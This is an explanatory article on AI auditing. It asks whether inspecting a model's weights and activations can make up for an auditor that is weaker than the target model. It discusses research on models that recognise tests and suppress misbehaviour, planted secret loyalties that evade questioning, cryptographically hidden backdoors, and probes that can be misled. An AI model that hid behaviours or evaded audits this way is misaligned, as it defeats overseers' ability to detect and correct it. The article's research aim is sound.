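# Access to a Model's Weights and Activations as a Substitute for Auditor Capability

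## Forms of access, and the ways an auditor can be outmatched

In an AI audit, an auditor checks whether an AI system, called the target model, meets some standard, such as a law, a treaty or its developer's own claims. The auditor may be a person, a team or another AI model. The target may be more capable than the auditor, for example by writing better code or knowing more biology. One proposed remedy is to let the auditor inspect the target's weights and activations as well as question it.

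Suppose two rival states agree that neither will deploy a model with a hidden loyalty to its maker, and that an AI inspector will check. Both want an inspector they have had years to examine, so they choose a model a generation older than the ones it must inspect. At first the inspector can only question the target model and read its answers. It runs several thousand scenarios and finds nothing, which could mean that the target has no hidden loyalty or that it concealed one. The states then give the inspector the target's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and let it run any analysis. This doesn't make the inspector more capable, but it provides evidence other than the target's answers.

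### What there is to look at

Take the text "The capital of France is". A language model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer multiplies and adds, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and hands a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the layers multiply by are the weights, and they stay the same for every sentence. The lists that come out of a layer are the activations, and they belong to this sentence alone. After the last layer the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary (these scores are the logits) and turns the scores into probabilities:

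p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If training went well, "Paris" gets most of the probability.

Let L = −log p("Paris"), which grows as the model gives the correct answer, "Paris", a lower probability. The gradient of L contains a derivative, ∂L/∂w, for each weight w, which measures how fast L would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeats the correction w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, over a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An auditor can also take gradients with respect to the activations and the numbers that represent the input, for example to compute which change to the input would push the model towards any given answer.

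A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Anyone who has the final weights can compute activations and gradients for any text, but cannot reconstruct earlier checkpoints from them. An auditor can get those only if the developer kept them and hands them over.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access below and matches each to the techniques it allows. An "attack" here is an input or other intervention that an auditor designs to make the model fail.

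| Access | What the auditor gets | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks developed on another model; automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Gradient-based and hybrid attacks; attacks on the activations; mechanistic interpretability (working out what computation the parts of a model perform); fine-tuning |
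| White-box | The full system, weights included | Copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at what the developer's own tests left out; use of the source code |

The first four rows are cumulative, while outside-the-box access is separate and can accompany any of them. White-box access differs from de facto white-box access only in letting the auditor take the model away. Auditors can do every analysis on the list without taking the model, which matters a good deal when a rival state has sent the inspector.

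Other papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. They list checkpoints under black-box access, because an auditor can query an earlier version of a model without seeing inside it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists checkpoints under white-box access and uses "grey-box" for access to deployment logs and prompts, without any access to internals. A claim that "grey-box access was enough" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

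In practice, outsiders mostly get the form of access in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". Sometimes outsiders get less. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they could not query the main model involved.

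### The argument over asking questions only

Casper and colleagues argue against purely black-box audits, first because a model has so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. The auditor tries those that seem relevant, and the result depends on that choice. Typical test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Asking the model to explain itself is unreliable, since language models often give justifications that do not match how they reached the answer.

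An auditor can find a failure by querying a model, but can't rule out failures with any finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions. Evidence from the model's internals might rule them out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be better evidence against political pandering than any number of even-handed transcripts.

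The example slightly overstates what a classifier can show. A classifier can fail because the information is absent or because the classifier is too weak to find it, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. A large model that has just read the user's opinions will also very probably represent them somewhere in its activations, whether or not it panders, so the reassuring result, a classifier that finds nothing, may be rare.

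Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the finished model. They conclude that only the finished model determines how the system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce very different models. They ask for black-box access to the finished model as a minimum. They use a car as an analogy. A black-box auditor can crash-test the car, while an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. Crash-testing has advantages. It requires no theory of the internals, still works after the developer changes the architecture, and can be done by someone without technical skill. They also write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

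Questioning a model requires only modest skill, which is a serious advantage for an outmatched auditor, and some audits need nothing more. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, which measure the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. An auditor can estimate these rates by sampling, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for stronger access there. They also say that black-box access is not always sufficient, so the two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the property under audit, because sampling can estimate an average over ordinary cases but does not find a rare behaviour behind an unknown trigger.

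The guarantee of faithfulness is harder to defend. Cen and Alur contrast AI systems with human hiring panels, whose members can easily spoil an audit by misreporting their preferences. Yet *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to growing evidence that sufficiently capable models recognise adversarial testing and selectively suppress misbehaviour. An auditor still collects the model's real answers to the test inputs, but those answers reflect its behaviour in deployment only if it treats the two situations alike. A model that can tell them apart could mislead an auditor much as a hiring panel could.

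### Four ways to fall short

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor declares a violation only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that presumption. The auditor's power is the probability of declaring a violation when there is one. In these terms, an outmatched auditor is one with low power, who is likely to pass a model that breaks the rule. Reversing the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who then has a reason to give the auditor more access to the model, but it doesn't improve the auditor's ability to interpret what that access reveals.

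Power can be low for several reasons, and access does not bear on them equally.

The auditor may fail to think of the input that would reveal a failure. Access looks most promising here, because gradients let a computer search for that input. Some of the strongest attacks on language models found this way look like gibberish to people, and Casper and colleagues consider it highly improbable that human intuition or a black-box search would find them. An auditor can also alter the activations directly instead of searching for an input, which may expose a failure whose trigger nobody has guessed. But someone still has to give the search a goal by specifying which output would count as a failure.

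A harder case is when the auditor can see the output but cannot judge it. For example, the target might submit a long piece of security software in which the auditor cannot tell a subtle vulnerability from a clever design. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early description of this difficulty, which he called the "informed oversight problem". He asked how an overseer can evaluate an agent's action when the agent has information about it that the overseer lacks. In one of his examples, an overseer wants original art but cannot distinguish it from plagiarism, while the agent can tell which it has produced. A reward based only on appearance would go to both.

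Access is the obvious remedy, but early writers on the problem already objected that an overseer may not understand what it sees. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes along with its action, so that it can use all the information the agent has. This works only if the overseer understands something of how the agent's mind is built. Christiano made a similar point about an agent that defends a computer system: an overseer who observes everything the agent observes can still miss what the agent understands. He did not think the overseer had to reverse-engineer the model completely. It needs to know what facts the model knows, and for a simple method such as linear regression, that may be nothing the overseer does not already know. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed a solution that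 requires describing a set of advice in which at least one piece would always expose the concealment. When the overseer is far less capable than the agent, the solution depends mainly on this assumption.

Access to a model's weights and activations can partly compensate for an auditor's poor judgement. An auditor who can't find the fault in code the target model wrote might still detect that the model internally represents the code as faulty, though there may be no such representation if the model made an honest mistake.

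A target that is holding back produces the same transcript as one that is behaving well, but an auditor could use activations to tell them apart. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes that auditors train probes, small classifiers that read activations, to predict whether the model is in a test or in deployment. If a probe consistently beats chance, the activations contain that information, however the model behaves in the test. This does not show that the model acts on the information, so the method is better at detecting an opportunity to cheat than at detecting cheating. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, since further training can bring out abilities that it does not display when asked.

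Finally, an auditor may lack the right hypothesis. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only with users who already held suitable extreme views. Five questioning techniques detected nothing, even when the auditor knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of tries. The smallest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, so the researchers who wrote the questions were hardly outmatched in general ability, and a smarter auditor could have failed in the same way.

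Weights and activations seem least likely to help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because many tools for reading them require the auditor to specify a target. A probe for disloyalty to the user will not find loyalty to a politician unless the two happen to overlap. Tools that list whatever a model represents, without needing a target, could suggest hypotheses. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, could too. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the poisoned examples, though less precisely as their share of the data fell.

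### Substitution as a testable claim

To say that access substitutes for capability is to say that, on a given audit task, a weaker auditor with inside access does at least as well as a stronger auditor without it. Write S(c, a) for the success rate of an auditor with capability c and access a. The claim is then:

S(weak, inside) ≥ S(strong, outside)

Substitution is different from uplift, which is the gain that a single auditor gets from a tool, S(c, inside) − S(c, outside). If access to the weights raises an old auditor's success rate from 10% to 40%, while a state-of-the-art auditor reaches 70% by questioning alone, the uplift is large but substitution has failed.

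Goyal and colleagues come closest to a general method for testing such trades. They treat access, data and computing power as resources, train auditing classifiers with each combination r, and record the best score P(r) among their designs. Combinations with equal scores form a level curve. If one curve contains both a high-access, low-compute combination and a low-access, high-compute one, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If the curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the score. They measure compute by the size of the classifier, from 500 to 200,000 parameters. This is very different from the ability to plan an investigation, but a researcher could put the auditor's capability on an axis instead. They also note that P(r) is a lower bound, since a better design might score higher with the same resources. Likewise, a weak auditor's failure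 with today's tools doesn't show that access is useless to it.

A fair trial has to let the auditor with access to the model's internals prompt the model too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) makes this a rule for evaluating white-box methods, on the grounds that anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly also prompt it. The stronger auditor in the comparison should be roughly as capable as the target, or the trial will show only that access closes some smaller gap in capability. The researchers also need to know the right answer in advance, which in practice means auditing models with flaws they planted themselves.

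Access could instead help capable auditors more than weak ones. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, gives some reason to expect this. Its AI auditors could not use the raw output of white-box tools, which was too long and noisy, and they sometimes failed to act on relevant evidence that a tool had shown them. This problem may shrink as auditing agents improve, but that would not help an inspector that its principals chose because it is an older model. Access could still make up for such an inspector's limited capability, but probably only where the tool does most of the interpreting before the inspector reads the result.

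## What inspecting a model can reveal in principle

Suppose an auditor questions a model for a week and finds nothing. A colleague then runs a white-box tool, which returns a list of words that includes a politician's name. The auditor asks the model about that politician and within an hour discovers that it is secretly loyal to him. The tool led to this discovery, but the auditor might have made it without the tool by asking about prominent politicians one by one. If so, the week of questioning failed mainly because the questions were poor.

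In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. If questioning alone could have uncovered a behaviour, an auditor who does better with a white-box tool may just be asking better questions. To separate the tool's effect from the effect of better questions, they give every auditor the same record of questions and answers, and train the models to explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all.

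The states that sent the inspector should care whether access to the weights or a better list of questions helped, even if an inspector who only wants to find the loyalty may not. A developer takes a risk by handing over its weights that it would not take if the inspector only used better questions.

### A ceiling on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. In their setting, the auditor has to predict a yes-or-no decision that the target model will make on a new input. They use these symbols:

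- D is the transcript: the inputs the auditor has already tried, with the model's answers.
- V is whatever explanation the model has given in words.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is the new input.
- Y is the model's decision on X, either 0 or 1.

Acc*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any rule can reach when it predicts Y from D, V and X. Acc*(D, V, W) is the highest accuracy when the rule can use W as well. Proposition 2.1 of the paper states:

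0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The gain is never negative, because a rule can ignore W. The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

If the tool's output carries 0.02 nats of information, it can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, because the square root of half of 0.02 is 0.1. Suppose that, given only the transcript and the explanation, the best predictor assigns "yes" a probability of 50% on every new input. The tool's output moves this to 60% on half of the inputs and to 40% on the other half. A predictor that follows the tool is now right 60% of the time, a gain of 10 points. The output in this example carries 0.0201 nats, so the gain is very close to the maximum.

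The gain in accuracy is often smaller than the ceiling. Suppose the predictor initially gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the tool's output changes that to 80% or 100%, equally often. The output carries about 0.075 nats of information, which puts the ceiling at a gain of 19 percentage points. But "yes" is still the best guess in both cases, so accuracy stays at 90%.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and ½. The tool can increase that distance only by changing the probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average change to the square root of half the information.

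W adds no information, and the ceiling is zero, if the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely or if the transcript alone determines every future answer.

### Information that an auditor can use

The proposition compares the best possible predictors, with unlimited time to compute an answer, so its ceiling does not limit how much real auditors can gain, since they miss much of what their evidence implies. For example, a model might decide on loans using two of the ten facts in each application, and a transcript might be consistent with only one such rule. An ideal predictor would already have worked out the rule from the transcript, so a tool that identifies the two facts would add nothing. A weaker auditor might not have worked it out, and could use the tool to go from guesswork to near-perfect accuracy.

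Zhong and colleagues conclude from the proposition that any improvement from W must come from information beyond the transcript and the explanation. This is true of ideal predictors, but in their experiments a language model worked out the rules, and it could also have improved because the tool saved it some reasoning. Saved reasoning matters most for the question of substitution, since a weaker auditor gets less out of the same evidence.

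*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to measure this. One of its examples is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. Under Claude Shannon's standard definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are worthless to an observer who can't break the code.

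Let F be the set of prediction rules that a given observer is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation x and assigns a probability f(y | x) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

H_F(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f(y | x) that any f in F achieves

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

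where H_F(Y) is the observer's uncertainty without X. If F contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's measure. Processing a message can never increase its Shannon information, but it can increase the usable information. Decryption does so for anyone who can read the language but can't break the code.

The same reasoning applies to audits. An auditor with the weights can calculate every activation and gradient, so an interpretability tool adds no Shannon information to the weights. It is valuable only because it makes the information in them usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about datasets, where a well-chosen feature creates no information but can make existing information easier to use. Training data and earlier checkpoints can add Shannon information as well as usable information, because the auditor can't reconstruct them from the weights.

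How much a tool helps depends on who uses it. A decrypted message is no use to a spy who has already broken the code, or to one who can't read the language. So an auditor of middling ability may gain the most from a tool. An inspector a generation older than its target might be in the range where tools help most, or below it. Theory can't determine which, but measurement might. Xu and colleagues show that an observer's usable information can be estimated from N examples, typically with an error that shrinks as 1/√N. Two states could estimate how much a tool helps their inspector by testing it on models with known flaws.

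*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that such an estimate assumes the examples used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. A developer that wants to hide something has a strong incentive to build a model unlike those examples. Xu and colleagues also assume that an observer can ignore an observation that doesn't help, which is why usable information is never negative. A real auditor may be unable to ignore noisy tool output of the kind that defeated the AI auditors in *AuditBench*, and may then do worse than it would have without the tool.

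### Estimating rare events from the weights

Access to weights can also reduce the computation needed to answer questions that an auditor could eventually answer by querying the model. To estimate how often a model produces a dangerous output, auditors usually run it on N random inputs and count the dangerous outputs. If the true probability is far below 1/N, the count will almost certainly be zero.

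*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate such probabilities without running a single input. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for theoretical approaches to AI safety. The method starts from a statistical summary of all the inputs, made up of averages, variances and correlations, and sometimes further terms that record how the distribution departs from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes the summary, until it reaches the output.

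In tests on simple networks 256 units wide, the algorithm could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. For events that rare, 5,695 samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero. An auditor needs no special insight to run the algorithm once someone has written it, which makes this kind of tool attractive for a weak auditor.

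The method is still a long way from a usable audit. It was tested on untrained networks with random weights, using random noise as input. In networks with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that some calculation from a network's mechanism can match any estimation procedure, but only given access to the process that selected the weights. They call the conjecture bold. For trained networks, they expect to need the training history.

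### When code reveals more than answers

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that the saving is sometimes so large that no feasible number of queries could replace the code. They were studying obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its text is unintelligible. Ideally, the rewritten text would reveal nothing that queries don't.

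Their proof begins with two small programs and two secret strings, a and b, each made of k random bits:

C(x) = b if x = a, and otherwise a string of zeros

T(program) = 1 if the program outputs b when given a, and otherwise 0

C works like a password check, where a is the password and b is the reply. T takes another program's text as input and tests whether that program gives the right reply to the password. A dummy program, Z, always outputs zeros. The auditor receives T and a second program, and has to work out whether the second program is C or Z.

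1. An auditor limited to queries sends strings to the unknown program. Unless it happens to send a, it gets zeros from C and Z alike. If k is 128, a trillion queries would include the password with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.
2. The auditor can also send programs to T. But T outputs 0 unless the submitted program turns a into b, and an auditor that knows neither string could write such a program only by extraordinary luck.
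3. An auditor with the code submits the text of the unknown program to T. If the result is 1, the program is C. If it is 0, the program is Z.

The first auditor can't take the third step because it has no text to submit. Obfuscating C makes no difference, since the obfuscated version must still turn a into b. Barak and colleagues merge the pair into a single program with an extra input that selects which half to run. The auditor then runs one half on the text of the other. They extend the result to circuits, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the result holds even for shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble simple artificial neurons.

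This is a clear case of access substituting for capability. A very weak auditor with the code is always right, while the strongest feasible auditor without it does no better than chance. But the weak auditor had to know which step to take. Barak and colleagues call the counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nothing in a language model obviously corresponds to T.

Reading a program's code does not always reveal more than querying it. Wee's *On Obfuscating Point Functions* shows that a password check on its own can hide the password even when its code is public, given a strong cryptographic assumption and a slightly looser definition of obfuscation. Unix computers store passwords in a similar way, and someone who steals the stored version can do little better than try likely passwords. If a model checked for a secret phrase in this way before showing a hidden behaviour, an auditor with the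 weights might still have to guess the phrase.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when full access is enough to catch a backdoor as it is triggered. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, which answers 0 or 1 to each input. The function must belong to a class that both players know.
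2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½. It sees the function's full description and must decide which pair it has.

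The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the attacker could take any two functions that disagree on one input, and nothing would show which was the original. The attacker must also commit to f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, it could present the removal of an old backdoor as the insertion of a new one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, and for neural networks it is roughly the number of parameters. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/(VC dimension), but has no such guarantee otherwise.

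The winning strategy is to train several new models, each on a fresh sample of the suspect function's answers, and take a vote of their outputs on the input being checked. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one in five chance of including any input where f and f* differ, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour. The sample must also be large enough to learn from, which is why ε has to be small. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch, provided the input being checked contains the trigger.

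The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Defence is sometimes much easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the defender only has to count the questions leading to the leaf. About one input in a trillion reaches a given leaf 40 questions deep. In a tree with a thousand leaves, a random input lands that deep at most about once in a billion times. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs such a leaf, so an input that reaches an unusually deep one gives the defender reason to suspect a backdoor.

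Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer. The defender needs hardly any skill, but the defence depends on the function being laid out as a tree. Thomas Read found an example of how much layout matters, a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on only a single input, the trigger. When the inputs are random, every part of the formula receives every possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for unusual internal activity would see none. If the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, one part is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise.

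For Boolean circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof makes the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient method exists for rewriting circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically. Cryptographers have built such a method from well-studied assumptions. In the theorem, the attacker can use any circuit of reasonable size, and the defender has no record of how the attacker made it.

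A defender with unlimited time would win this same game, so the circuit does contain the information, but an efficient defender can't extract it. Access does not replace capability here, though a more capable defender would do no better if it also had to be efficient.

### From worst cases to trained models

A worst-case theorem shows that no efficient method works on every model, but it leaves open whether one works on the models people train. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the 2024 results to a model that learns, without anyone intending it, to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. It says the cryptographic construction is very unlikely to arise from ordinary training. But it adds that a network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and that most trained networks remain largely unintelligible to researchers.

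The encouraging results may not carry over to trained models either. The voting strategy works because the trigger is random, but a deceptive model would misbehave when its reasoning led it to conclude that training was over, and new models trained in the same way might learn to do this too. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the reasoning itself, but few examples exist so far.

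Worst-case results are more relevant to deliberate concealment, because a state that plants a loyalty in its model is a real attacker with time and expert help. Cryptographers have shown that some behaviours can be planted so that no efficient inspection of the weights will find them. Researchers have also trained models that mislead tools for reading activations. But a proof about Boolean circuits does not show that a developer could build the same concealment into a competitive language model, or do it without leaving other traces.

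An inspector that checks a model before deployment has to judge the whole model without a trigger to examine, while the defender in the game only has to judge one input. This is an argument for letting the inspector also monitor the model in use.

The most promising extra evidence may be a record of the model's training. In the impossibility proof, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that the training record might help in a similar way, even if the finished model is obfuscated. The record is likely to help most when nobody meant to hide anything, since a developer that planted a behaviour would also have a motive to falsify the record.

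## Classifiers trained on activations

A probe estimates from a model's activations whether the text has some property, such as being false or asking for help with a cyberattack. It is the simplest tool for making use of the information in activations. Researchers popularised probes in the second half of the 2010s to find out whether a network's layers held grammatical information (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Auditors use probes to look for properties that matter to safety.

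### How a linear probe works

An auditor who wants a probe for true and false statements would build one like this:

1. Collect statements and label each one, with y = 1 for true ("The city of Paris is in France") and y = 0 for false.
2. Run each statement through the target model and record the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token, since that position can draw on the whole statement.
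3. Fit a direction w, which has one number for each number in h, and an offset b, so that the formula in step 4 gives high values for the true statements and low values for the false ones.
4. For a new statement, record h and compute p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ turns the total into a probability: a total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and a total of −2 gives 12%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters and is small enough to train on a laptop.

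Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe ranks almost everything backwards.

A weighted sum cannot do much reasoning, so a probe's success is evidence of what the target model has already computed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of several models. The probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers for statements about cities, but worked only at much later layers for equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". The probe cannot do the division itself, so it was reading the result of arithmetic that the target had done in the layers between.

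Classifiers trained on activations are attractive to an auditor less capable than the target model because the target's own layers convert information into a form the auditor can use. A linear classifier only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it could not do this conversion itself.

### What the labels leave open

The auditor can label only the examples it can judge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC asked how to get a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. They worried mainly that a system trained on checkable answers to read the model's knowledge might learn to report what the auditor would believe rather than what the model knows.

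Suppose an inspector labels a thousand short programs as safe or sabotaged, all simple enough for it to judge correctly. One probe that fits these labels detects whether the target represents a program as sabotaged. Another detects whether the target predicts that a reviewer like the inspector would think so. A capable model may well represent both. The two probes give the same results on all thousand programs but differ when the sabotage is too subtle for the inspector to recognize, which is when it needs the probe. Labelling another thousand simple programs would not distinguish them. If the inspector mislabels some programs, the second probe fits the labels better than the first.

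A probe can also fit its training labels by learning something else other than truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) notes that if the target answers every training question truthfully, a probe may learn to predict the target's output and ignore whether it is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and points out that reading the activations before the answer begins does not fix it, because the labels for the target's output and for the truth are still identical. A probe could also track common opinion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that because models learn largely by imitating human text, truth probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. Such probes would be least useful when the target knows something that people don't.

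### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen and colleagues designed an experiment to test which reading a probe learns in practice. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition set, for example, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high when the name is Bob.

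The hardest test trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probes had therefore seen neither a hard question nor an untruthful answer. The best type reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that simply followed Bob's mistakes would have scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The easy-to-hard probe thus recovered about three quarters of the gap:

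(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Results varied widely around the average. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but 40% on science questions. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, a rule that needs only the labelled easy questions.

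These results favour the hopeful answer to ARC's question, but the setting was easy. A single word in the prompt triggered the mistakes, and training did not reward the models for hiding what they knew. The "hard" questions were hard for models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers already had the answers.

Later work has tested how far this transfer extends. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained only on simple statements transferred well to logical variations of them and to short question answering. Poulis and colleagues increased the number of reasoning steps needed to check a statement, and transfer degraded significantly after a few steps. This fits with their success on equations. A probe trained on arithmetic can read the result at a late layer, but one trained on facts about cities may use the wrong direction. An inspector that can label only easy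 statements would then have the wrong probe for harder ones.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an inspector's. The easy set used to train the probe consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger, and one of the hard tasks was to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on number comparisons surprisingly helps with detecting sabotage, probably because the prompt includes a question about whether the commands are suspicious, followed by "yes" or "no". The target classifies the commands, and the probe only has to detect which of the two answers fits.

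In both experiments, the more capable targets were easier to read. Mallen and colleagues also found that the recovered share of the gap rose with the base model's capability. If this pattern continues, a growing capability gap would not by itself make a probe fail, because a more capable target computes more that the probe can detect. But Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude models that deliberately interfere with the method, which a very capable target might do.

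The methods did worse in the other tests. In one, the target was given two solutions to a maths problem, along with a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy because they were partly picking up the character's opinion, which is close to ARC's worry. With political statements, almost every method sorted by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was about factual accuracy. The methods' confidence was also about as high on matters of political opinion, which have no factual answer, as on maths, so an inspector might mistake the target's ignorance for knowledge.

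### Probes against language-model monitors

To measure how far access to activations can substitute for auditor capability, researchers can compare a probe with a language model that reads the same text but has no access to the activations.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. It uses synthetic conversations for training and tests the probes on six other datasets, most of which consist of real text. The main probe is slightly more complex than a linear one. It scores each token along one direction and uses a second direction to weight each token's score.

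The probe had an average AUROC above 0.91. It beat monitors with one billion parameters and performed about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion, but monitors with 27 and 70 billion did better. On this task, inside access to a 70-billion-parameter model therefore let a very simple classifier match an outside reader, but only one roughly a seventh of that model's size. The probe also used about a millionth of the computing power. That figure assumes that the target is already running to serve its users, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. An inspector that has to run the target itself must include that computation too.

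The gap between the probe and the best language model is clearer at a strict threshold. With false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the language model caught 55%. The probe also raised false alarms because of single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

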